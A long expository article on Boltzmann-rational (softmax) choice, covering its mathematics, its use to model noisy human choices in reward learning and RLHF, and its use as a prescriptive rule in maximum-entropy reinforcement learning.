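# Boltzmann-rational choice as a model of people and as a rule for AI action

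## One formula, two uses

Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so every option has some chance of being chosen and better options have a higher chance. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax function, and economists call it the logit model. The name Boltzmann comes from physics, where the same expression gives the probability of finding a system at a given energy.

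Researchers use the rule in two ways. Some use it to predict what imperfect choosers, usually people, will do, so that a machine can infer what people want from their choices. Others recommend it as the way an artificial agent should choose.

### Reward, policy and the rule

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. If an option has several possible outcomes, its expected reward is the average of their rewards, weighted by probability. When one choice leads to others, the action's value, written Q, also includes the reward the agent can expect afterwards.

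A policy is an agent's rule for picking actions. It may be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or it may attach probabilities to the actions and leave the pick to chance. Maximising means always taking the option with the highest expected reward. The Boltzmann rule is a policy of the chancy kind:

probability of option a = exp(β × reward of a) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × reward) over all options)

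Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature, β, is zero or more and sets how strongly choice favours better options. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches always choosing a best option. Some authors call β the rationality, optimality or precision parameter. Others use the temperature, 1/β, instead.

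Suppose an agent has three options worth 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the agent picks the options with probability 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its average reward is 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1, or 1.58, while a maximising agent gets 2. At β = 3 the probability of picking the best option is 0.95, and the average reward rises to 1.95.

Raising β never lowers the average reward. In a single choice, the average rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the policy, which is never negative. Pitis (2026) shows in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that the same holds over long sequences of choices, and also gives a limit on how much the rule can lose. For a single choice among n options, the average reward is at most ln(n)/β below the maximum. With three options, this limit is 1.10 at β = 1 and 0.37 at β = 3, compared with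 actual losses of 0.42 and 0.05 in the example.

### Differences, odds and the scale of reward

Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum at the bottom of the formula and leaves

probability of a ÷ probability of b = exp(β × (reward of a − reward of b)).

Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, a tutorial largely for cognitive scientists, treat this line as the key to the formula. It shows that only differences in reward matter, so options worth 102, 101 and 100 get the same probabilities as options worth 2, 1 and 0. It also shows that β is the logarithm of the odds between two options whose rewards differ by one unit. At β = 5, the better of two such options is about 150 times as likely as the other, and doubling β squares those odds.

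No third option appears in the line, so the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. In the example, the odds of the best option over the middle one are 2.72 to 1. If the worthless option is removed, the probabilities of the other two become 0.731 and 0.269, and the odds are still 2.72 to 1. Adding a fourth option worth 2 lowers the probabilities of all the others but does not change those odds. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on IIA in 1959.

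Many random policies lack the property. Pitis contrasts the Boltzmann rule with the common ε-greedy rule, which takes the best option most of the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random. If it picks at random one tenth of the time, then with all three options present, the best has a probability of 0.933 and the middle one 0.033, odds of 28 to 1. Without the worthless option, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the odds drop to 19 to 1, although nothing about the two remaining options has changed.

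Adding a constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every reward by a constant can change them. If the rewards 2, 1 and 0 are in euros and a programmer enters them in cents, as 200, 100 and 0, while leaving β at 1, the agent will take the best option practically every time. Setting β to 0.01 restores the old behaviour. Franke and Degen prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. We can therefore infer only the product of β and the reward scale from observed choices, and Pitis concludes that claims about the "right" temperature are meaningless until that scale is fixed. Readers can't tell how careful a chooser with β = 3 is unless they also know the unit of reward.

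### Three meanings of "proportional"

Writers often describe chancy choice loosely, as picking options "in proportion to" how good they are. The phrase can cover three different rules.

The Boltzmann rule makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its reward. Another rule makes the probability proportional to the reward itself, so options worth 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of two thirds, one third and zero. Under both rules, the relative odds of two options don't depend on the other options. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the Boltzmann probabilities but not the raw-reward ones. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged but makes the three options almost equally likely under the raw-reward rule. The raw-reward rule also doesn't work with negative rewards, because a probability can't be negative.

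Some AI systems do choose in proportion to raw reward. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build an object such as a molecule piece by piece. *Improving Generative Flow Networks with Path Regularization* (2022) describes the aim of their training as making each finished object appear with probability proportional to its reward R, which must not be negative. This is the same as following the Boltzmann rule at β = 1 with log R as the reward, because the exponential undoes the logarithm. Whether a system follows the Boltzmann rule can therefore depend on which quantity is called its reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) uses this relabelling, with an added term for the steps of construction, to treat GFlowNet training as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) with a bonus for spreading choices out.

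Under probability matching, the remaining rule, a person chooses each option as often as it turns out to be right, regardless of its reward. For example, a player might have to guess the next colour of a lamp that shows red 70% of the time and green 30%, in no predictable order. With probability matching, the player guesses red 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always guessing red would be right 70% of the time.

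If each correct guess earns one point, matching and the raw-reward rule give the same result, which may be one reason people confuse them. They give different results once the reward changes. The table gives the share of guesses that go to red under each rule.

| Rule | One point per correct guess | A correct green guess earns two | Ten extra points for every guess, right or wrong | One point per correct guess, counted in tenths |
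|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Proportional to raw reward | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Probability matching | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Maximising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Why a mixture never beats its best component

In both the lamp game and the three-option example, maximising earns at least as much expected reward as any randomised rule. To see why, let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities a policy gives to n options, r₁ to rₙ their expected rewards, and r* the largest of those rewards.

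Expected reward of the policy = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ, which is linear in the probabilities.

No reward exceeds r* and the probabilities add up to one, so this sum is at most p₁r* + p₂r* + … + pₙr* = r*.

The two sides are equal only when all the probability is on options that tie for best. The Boltzmann rule at any finite β gives every option some probability, so its expected value is below the maximum unless all the options are worth the same. The result also applies to sequences of choices. Pitis notes that when an agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, there is always an optimal deterministic policy.

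*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) presents this as the standard Bayesian argument against randomising. It is Bayesian because it assumes that the agent can assign a probability to every relevant state of the world, and so calculate each option's expected reward. It also assumes that an option is worth the same whether the agent picks it outright or at random. This second assumption fails if, for example, an opponent at rock-paper-scissors learns the player's probabilities before moving. The choice of probabilities then affects what each move is worth, and the player does best by playing all three moves equally often. When both assumptions hold, randomising can break a tie but cannot raise the expected reward.

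### Describing and prescribing

The proof is about what an agent ought to do, so it is not an objection to using the formula to predict what someone will do. A diner who orders the second-best dish one time in four loses a little enjoyment, but a model that predicts those orders is still a good model of the diner.

The Boltzmann rule can be used descriptively, to predict how a person or system chooses, and is then judged by how well it fits the actual choices. It can also be used prescriptively, to advise an agent how to choose, but then the agent needs a reason to follow it. Pitis makes this distinction explicitly. Luce wanted to model human choice, while Pitis takes IIA and related conditions as constraints on what an agent should do.

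In most of the literature, the descriptive use concerns people and the prescriptive use concerns machines, but neither use requires this.

When the formula describes a person, the usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training chatbots in which people compare two answers and mark the better one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls the Boltzmann rule the standard model of human decisions in this setting. Under this model, a rater is more likely to pick the answer with the higher reward, and the probability rises as the gap in reward widens. At β = 1, a rater would pick the better of two answers 73% of the time if their rewards differed by one unit.

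The same formula can describe an AI system's choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, such as paying into a shared fund. They fitted a version of the Boltzmann rule to the models' choices, with additions such as a tendency to repeat the last move. The fit estimated β together with the weight each model placed on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality between the two and the environment. Because the fit cannot separate β from the overall size of those weights, the researchers had to fix that size in advance. They also warn against reading the formula as a mechanism, because a language model may reason imperfectly and produce this pattern of choices without computing any such values or applying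 any such rule.

Icard illustrates advice to a person with a diner who returns to the same restaurant and wonders whether to order the usual dish or try something new. An influential idea in reinforcement learning is to choose each dish with a probability proportional to how good one expects it to be, so that the diner orders favourites often but eventually tries unknown dishes. This wording fits the raw-reward rule better than the exponential one, and is an example of how loosely "proportional" is used. Icard adds that on a last visit it may be most sensible to order whatever looks best.

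*Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, recommends the Boltzmann rule for an AI system to follow. It objects that when an ε-greedy learning program picks at random, it tries hopeless actions as often as promising ones. The Boltzmann rule weights each action by the exponential of its estimated value, so more of the trials go to actions that might prove best.

The formula does not show which use an author intends, even when the chooser is a learner in both cases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also describes a learner that picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated reward. There the rule represents the learner's inability to maximize the true reward, and explicitly not learning or exploration. With β fixed, that inability persists even after the learner's estimates become accurate. The randomness that the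 textbook recommends for exploration is therefore a shortcoming in this model.

The question is whether the rule's usefulness as a description gives any reason to act by it and, if not, what else could. Anyone who argues for acting by the rule has to answer the linearity proof, either by denying that expected reward is all that counts or by identifying circumstances in which the proof's assumptions fail. They must also explain why the agent should randomise by this formula and no other. One possible justification, which needs separate treatment, is that the agent is unsure what its own objective is and so cannot directly identify the option with the highest reward.

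## Using the rule to describe a noisy person

To infer people's preferences from their choices, a machine needs an assumption about how choices depend on preferences, which statisticians call an observation model. The simplest one assumes that people always choose the option they like best. Under that model, if someone who prefers tea picks coffee once, the machine wrongly rules out that they prefer tea. The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes and treats serious ones as less likely than minor ones.

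Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the rule to many kinds of human behaviour. The modeller lists the options the person had, works out what each would mean for the machine's behaviour, and applies the rule to the rewards of those behaviours. When a person compares two robot movements, the options are the two movements. When a person switches a robot off, the alternative was to leave it running, so the modeller treats the button press as a choice of a motionless robot over whatever the robot was about to do. The same method works for spoken instructions and physical shoves, with a different list of options for each.

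Researchers still build on this scheme. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to select informative examples for a machine that is learning a reward. *MAVRL* (2026) uses the rule to generate artificial human feedback, with β set to 5 for comparisons. Experiments on artificial feedback can show that a program recovers rewards from choices that follow the rule, but not that people's choices follow it.

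### Where the formula came from

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry modelled comparisons between two items by giving each item a positive strength. An item's chance of winning was its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Luce's choice axiom of 1959, the source of IIA, extends this to any number of options. Each option has a weight, and its probability of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight.

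The axiom does not specify how an option's weight depends on its reward. Setting the weight to exp(β × reward) gives the Boltzmann rule. In *Conditional logit analysis of qualitative choice behavior* (1973), the economist Daniel McFadden connected the formula to a theory in which people choose the option worth most to them, but random disturbances affect what each option is worth. Papers on reward learning, such as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), still cite both Luce and McFadden.

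### A person who maximises with disturbances

Suppose option i has reward rᵢ and a random disturbance εᵢ, and the person takes the option with the largest total, rᵢ + εᵢ. The disturbances are independent and are drawn again for every choice. They follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). A larger β means smaller disturbances, and at β = 1 their standard deviation is 1.28.

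The Boltzmann rule follows in three steps. Let S be the sum of exp(β × reward) over all options.

1. The probability density of option i's total at a value t is β exp(−β(t − rᵢ)) × exp(−exp(−β(t − rᵢ))).
2. Option i wins with a total of t if every other total is lower. The probability of this is the product of exp(−exp(−β(t − rⱼ))) over all the other options j. Multiplying it by the density gives β exp(βrᵢ) exp(−βt) × exp(−S exp(−βt)).
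3. Integrating over all values of t, with the substitution u = exp(−βt), gives exp(βrᵢ) ÷ S.

The result depends on how the disturbances are distributed. Franke and Degen point out that a Gumbel distribution makes large positive disturbances more common than large negative ones, and that normally distributed disturbances do not produce the formula. The derivation also fails if near-duplicate options share a disturbance.

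Franke and Degen treat the disturbances as errors in the person's assessment of the options. On this reading, someone who prefers tea and takes coffee has made a mistake, and the probabilities reflect the person's own noise. Economists often treat the disturbances instead as parts of an option's value that the person can see and the analyst cannot. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) describe them this way in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. After a bad night's sleep, for example, coffee might be the better drink. The person then makes no mistakes, and the probabilities reflect the analyst's ignorance. Both readings predict the same choice frequencies, so a record of choices alone can't show which is right.

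### A modeller who knows only the average

Jeon and colleagues reach the same formula without making any claim about how the person thinks. Their modeller knows only the reward of every option and how far the person's average reward falls short of the maximum. Many sets of choice probabilities would produce that average. The modeller picks the set with the highest entropy, which is the sum of −p log p over the options, following a principle of the physicist Edwin Jaynes. This is the most spread-out set that fits, so it adds the least information to what the modeller already knows.

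To find it, the modeller maximises entropy while holding the average reward at its known value and the sum of the probabilities at one. With β as the multiplier for the first constraint and λ for the second, the condition for a maximum is

−log pᵢ − 1 + βrᵢ − λ = 0 for every option i.

The solution has pᵢ proportional to exp(βrᵢ), with β chosen to give the right average. β falls as the shortfall grows, and reaches 0 when the person does no better than picking at random.

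Here the probabilities express the modeller's ignorance. The person may be following a definite rule that the modeller doesn't know. (Franke and Degen also read the derivation as advice to an agent, which is a different claim.)

Jeon and colleagues present the shortfall as a version of satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They conclude that satisficing and the Boltzmann rule are equivalent. This conclusion is too strong, because the derivation uses only the average reward. The table compares three ways of choosing among options worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and each way has an average reward of 0.75. The last two ways of choosing are Franke and Degen's examples.

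| Way of choosing | Option worth 1 | Option worth 0.5 | Option worth 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either option worth at least 0.5, equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| An arbitrary mixture | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1.67 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The person in the first row satisfices in Simon's sense and never takes the worthless option, but the Boltzmann rule predicts that they will take it 12% of the time. A modeller who knew about the satisficing threshold should include it, and would then get a different formula.

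### Inferring a preference for tea

Suppose a person prefers either tea or coffee by one unit of reward, and an assistant does not know which. The assistant first treats the two possibilities as equally likely and models the person with the Boltzmann rule at β = 1. Over four mornings, the person picks tea three times and coffee once.

1. If the person prefers tea, the probability of picking tea on any morning is e ÷ (e + 1), or 0.73, and the probability of picking coffee is 0.27. If the person prefers coffee, these numbers swap.
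2. Each choice of tea therefore multiplies the odds that the person prefers tea by 0.73 ÷ 0.27, which is e. Each choice of coffee divides the odds by e.
3. Three teas and one coffee multiply the odds by e × e × e ÷ e, or e², which is about 7.4.
4. The odds started at 1 to 1, so they are now 7.4 to 1, and the probability that the person prefers tea is 88%.
5. The expected advantage of tea over coffee is 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 1, or 0.76.

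If the assistant has nothing more to learn, it should now serve tea every time. If it instead applied the Boltzmann rule to its own estimate, again at β = 1, it would serve coffee with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.76)), or 32% of the time. Each coffee has an expected loss of 0.76, so the average loss is 0.24 per drink.

The noise belongs in the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's choices under each possible preference. Without noise, at infinite β, neither preference could have produced both teas and coffees, so the calculation would have no answer. The person's slips give the assistant a reason to be cautious about the evidence, but no reason to make slips of its own.

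The assistant should still use the rule to model the person rather than to choose its own actions, even if the person really wanted the occasional coffee. Suppose the assistant knows that tea is better by one unit on average, and that Gumbel disturbances with β = 1 change what each drink is worth from day to day. Letting the person choose is worth 0.31 more per drink than always serving tea, because the person can see when coffee is better. If the assistant instead copies the person's frequencies and serves coffee at random 27% of the time, it does 0.27 worse per drink than always serving tea, because its choice of when to serve coffee is unrelated to when the person wants it.

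### How researchers judge the model

Researchers judge an observation model by how well it predicts choices and by how accurately it lets a machine infer the reward. A common measure of predictive fit is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each choice the person made. A lower score means a better fit. On the four drink choices, the rule with β = 1 and a preference for tea scores 0.56, while a model that gives both drinks equal probability scores 0.69.

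The inferred reward is harder to check because nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers simulate people with known rewards or ask volunteers to pursue a stated goal. They then measure how much true reward a machine loses by maximising the inferred reward instead. In using this measure, they already assume that the person is noisy and that the machine maximises.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) used the rule to test what happens when the machine assumes the wrong β. Simulated people moved around small grids in which the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The machine first fitted β to five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. It then used five pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 candidates. Ghosal and colleagues compared this method with assuming β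 = 1 and with using the true β.

When the feedback was very noisy, assuming β = 1 led to much larger losses, while the fitted β did about as well as the true one. Underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. The tea example shows why. At an assumed β of 3, the same four choices give odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1, for tea. If the assistant had good earlier evidence that the person prefers coffee, at odds of 10 to 1, the four mornings would overturn it at β = 3 but not at β = 1.

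Ghosal and colleagues also prove two results that explain the asymmetry. If a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, but if they make none, the true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates whatever β the machine assumes. They therefore advise underestimating β rather than overestimating it.

A low guess can still cause problems when the machine also decides what to ask. Jeon and colleagues had found in simulations that it was best to start with demonstrations, in which the person shows the machine what to do, and move to comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on β. Demonstrations were more informative for consistent people, and comparisons for erratic ones. In one simulation, people were erratic in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very consistent in comparisons (β = 10). Assuming β = 1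 for both made the machine ask the wrong questions.

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven volunteers, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where the volunteers made few mistakes. The gain was largest when the machine chose the questions. Seven people are too few to estimate the benefit elsewhere, and the method requires people to act on a reward that the researchers already know.

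The same study shows that a good fit does not guarantee a correct reward. Some of the simulated people had systematic biases, which no β could represent exactly. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not with people who were too optimistic. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann rule could match the behaviour closely, yet the machine still did worse than one that modelled the bias. Many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

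### When one β is not enough

Ghosal and colleagues fitted one β for each kind of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that contains it. β is close to 1 when that probability is low and close to 0 when it is high, so a comparison that probably reflects a bias has almost no effect on the inferred reward.

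The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, and labeled the biased answer as better three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. Because the labels were artificial, the experiment shows that the method can filter out biases planted in the data, but not how well it would work with real raters. Lowering β can reduce the weight of a biased choice, but it can't turn that choice into evidence for the other answer.

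β varies between people as well. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known and β could be measured directly. It ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six.

In most preference data, the true difference is unknown. If raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. The rule treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Response times can help separate them. In the bar experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference.

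Xing also tested the rule on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model has a single score and the rule holds, then for any three models A, B and C, the log odds of A over B plus the log odds of B over C must equal the log odds of A over C. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained. Chance alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and would leave 4.2% or more in fewer than one case in a hundred.

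The rule therefore fits these votes very closely, but not exactly. The best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and more than half of that was probably sampling noise. The misfit may not come from differences in attention, since the votes mix many people and many questions. The evidence against the rule weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

Even when the rule predicts choices with only small errors, the inferred reward can be seriously wrong. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters favour the better answer in every pair, but they notice B's advantage over C much more easily than A's advantage over either. The log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. The best-fitting scores put B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. More votes would not help,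 because the error comes from assuming the same β for all three pairs.

### People who repeat their mistakes, and people who are still learning

The tea calculation treats every morning as a separate piece of evidence. If the person drinks tea out of habit, the calculation overstates what the assistant knows. Thirty teas in a row would give odds of e³⁰, more than ten trillion to one, even though those teas might reflect little more than one decision made long ago.

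*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) found that this assumption can make the rule useless for prediction. The study tested models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each model predicted a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. The Boltzmann model was given the reward, yet in all three kitchen layouts it was no more accurate than random guessing.

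Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the failure with a person who walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. The Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. It treats each detour as an independent error, so if the reward is already known, past detours don't help predict future ones. People tend to repeat what they did before in the same situation, even when it isn't the best choice.

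Their alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies. It assumes that a person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, and then sticks to it. The model starts with a probability for each policy and updates these probabilities as the person acts. In the game Overcooked, with less than three minutes of data from a player, it predicted actions nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recorded human play. The standard model therefore seems to fail more because it treats a person's successive choices as independent than because it uses the exponential formula.

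Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the rule can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the reward from behaviour alone. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that this is too sweeping, because fitting β improved the inferred rewards even for some simulated people who did not follow the rule. But those people's choices were still noisy from one step to the next, so the improvement may not extend to the Overcooked players, whose mistakes were consistent.

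People also change as they learn what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell ask what a machine can infer by watching such a person. They compare a learner whose average loss of reward per choice shrinks to zero over time with the Boltzmann learner described earlier, whose β stays fixed while its estimates improve.

From the first kind of learner, the machine can be sure of learning only which option is best. If a person has tea every day, the machine can't tell whether tea is far better than coffee or exactly as good. With a Boltzmann learner, the machine can also estimate the differences in reward by counting how often the person picks each option, taking logarithms and dividing by β. In the tea example, if the size of the preference were unknown, three teas to one coffee would suggest an advantage of log 3, or 1.10. Abdel Sadek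 and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough and keeps picking every option often enough.

This is possible because the person keeps making mistakes, and how often they make them shows how much worse the other options are. The result is a theorem about an idealised learner, not a finding about people. It also requires the machine to know β in advance, and its guarantee is weakest for options the person rarely picks.

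## Using the rule to prescribe what an agent does

An agent that knows the reward of every option does best by choosing the one with the highest reward, so a designer who wants it to follow the Boltzmann rule must give it a different goal. The usual goal is expected reward plus a bonus for spreading choices out. Researchers call training on this sum maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

### Reward plus entropy

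For a single choice among n options, the agent sets the probabilities p₁ to pₙ to maximise

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ + H/β,

where H is the entropy, the sum of −p log p. It is zero when the agent always picks the same option, and reaches its maximum of log n when all options are equally likely. A larger β makes the bonus smaller.

The Boltzmann rule is the only solution. The algebra resembles the derivation in which a modeller knew only a person's average reward, but there the entropy expressed the modeller's ignorance, and here it is part of what the agent is after. Let S be the sum of exp(β × reward) over all options, and let πᵢ be the Boltzmann probability of option i, which is exp(βrᵢ)/S. Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = (log πᵢ + log S)/β. Substituting this for each reward turns the objective into

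(log S)/β − (1/β) × the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/πᵢ).

The sum at the end is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every pᵢ equals πᵢ. The highest possible total is therefore (log S)/β, and only the Boltzmann rule reaches it.

With options worth 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, S is 11.11 and its logarithm is 2.41. The agent values the menu at 2.41, although the best option is worth 2 and the agent will average 1.58. The difference between 2.41 and 1.58, which is 0.83, is the entropy bonus.

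| Policy | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best option | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| All three equally often | 1 | 1.10 | 2.10 |

By this measure, even picking at random beats always taking the best option. The linearity proof still holds for the column of average rewards, but the agent is maximising something else.

### Looking ahead

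When one choice leads to others, ordinary reinforcement learning uses the Bellman equation. It sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, and the value of a situation to the value of its best action. The soft Bellman equation replaces the best action's value with the logarithm of a sum:

Q(s, a) = reward of a in s + γ × the expected value of V(next situation)

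V(s) = (1/β) × log of the sum of exp(β × Q(s, a)) over all actions a

The discount factor γ is normally below one, so later rewards count for less. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that a computer can solve the equation by applying the two lines repeatedly, and that the best policy for reward plus entropy is then the Boltzmann rule applied to Q. As β grows, V approaches the value of the best action, and the equation approaches the ordinary one.

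These Q values include future entropy bonuses, so the agent also seeks out situations where it can act randomly later. Haarnoja and colleagues stress that this differs from applying the Boltzmann rule to ordinary action values, which randomizes the agent's current choice without giving it a reason to seek such situations.

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. The left room has one button, worth 1, and the right room has ten buttons, all worth 0. At β = 1 and without discounting, the left room has a soft value of 1 and the right room has a soft value of log 10, or 2.30. If the agent applies the Boltzmann rule to these soft values, it goes right 79% of the time and earns 0.21 on average. If it applied the rule to the rooms' ordinary values, 1 and 0, it would go right only 27% of the time and earn 0.73. The phrase "Boltzmann agent" can refer to an agent that uses either kind of value.

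### What engineers use the bonus for

The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes its aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". The researchers tested it on simulated robots learning to move. The algorithm matched other methods on the easier tasks and did much better on the harder ones, including a humanoid with 21-dimensional actions. When they removed the entropy bonus and trained a deterministic policy instead, results varied widely between training runs.

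The bonus helped the agent learn, but the researchers removed most of the resulting randomness for the final tests. They had the trained agent take the average of its action distribution instead of sampling from it, because this generally earned more reward. The algorithm was also sensitive to the scale of the rewards, which plays the role of β, so they had to tune the scale for each task. When rewards were too small, the agent acted almost uniformly at random. When they were too large, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck on a poor solution.

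Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, argue that evaluating the deterministic policy weakens the usual defence that randomness helps exploration, because the random policy may not be what researchers should be optimising. Another common defence is that the entropy bonus smooths the optimisation problem, but this does not explain why solving a smoother, different problem should solve the original one. A third defence treats control as statistical inference about which actions lead to success. They reply that directly maximising the likelihood of success in that framework would make an agent seek risk.

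They also note that utility theory supports maximising expected reward, while the entropy bonus had no comparable foundation. Their proposal relies on rewards being hidden or adversarial, whereas Pitis looks for a foundation that applies even when the agent knows the value of every action.

### The price in ordinary reward

To see how much reward the bonus can cost, let J be a policy's expected ordinary reward over time and H its total entropy, both discounted in the same way. The Boltzmann agent maximises J + H/β, so its total is at least as high as that of a policy that maximises J alone. It can therefore lose no more in J than it gains in H/β. With n actions at every step, H is at most log n/(1 − γ), which gives

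loss of ordinary reward ≤ log n/(β(1 − γ)).

If an agent faces the three-option choice repeatedly, with γ = 0.99 and β = 1, always taking the best option is worth 200 in total. The bound on the loss is 110, and the actual loss is about 42.

The bound falls only in proportion to 1/β, which is too pessimistic when β is large. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a sharper result for problems with finitely many situations and actions. If Δ is the smallest amount by which any non-optimal action falls short of the best one, the loss shrinks like exp(−Δβ), apart from a factor that changes only as a power of β. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponential rate, so the rate cannot be improved. In a single choice among options worth 2, 1 and 0, Δ is 1. At β = 10, the 1/β bound is 0.11, but the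 actual loss is about 0.00005.

The proof that average reward never falls as β rises takes only a few lines. Compare the best policies for two values of β, and let J₁ and H₁ belong to the higher value, β₁, and J₂ and H₂ to the lower value, β₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own β:

J₁ + H₁/β₁ ≥ J₂ + H₂/β₁

J₂ + H₂/β₂ ≥ J₁ + H₁/β₂

Adding the two lines and cancelling J₁ and J₂ shows that H₁ is no greater than H₂. The first line then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ (H₂ − H₁)/β₁, which is at least zero. Pitis points out that the same argument works for bonuses other than entropy.

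An agent that can solve its problem exactly therefore gains no ordinary reward from keeping β finite. This result does not cover learning, where soft actor-critic did worse when the rewards were scaled too high. So some researchers treat the entropy bonus as temporary. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) shrink it to zero, so that training settles on one particular optimal policy when there are several.

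At a fixed β, the bonus can make an agent prefer a hopeless situation to a promising one. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and earns 1 if the new number is between −0.1 and 0.1, but loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it does.

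With a continuous range of actions, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral, so the soft value depends on the width of the acceptable range. At β = 1, ignoring a slight discount, the good state has a soft value of 1 + log 0.2, or −0.61, and the bad state has −1 + log 2, or −0.31. The agent therefore prefers the bad state, where it is certain to lose but can act more randomly. Raising β above about 1.2 would reverse this preference. In practice, soft actor-critic did learn to choose the bad state, while proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that does not maximise entropy in this way, learned to choose the good one.

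Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large. In any problem with continuous actions, they can add states that leave the ordinary optimal policy unchanged but make the maximum-entropy agent follow the worst policy. The bound on the loss does not prevent this, because it depends on the number of actions, which is infinite here.

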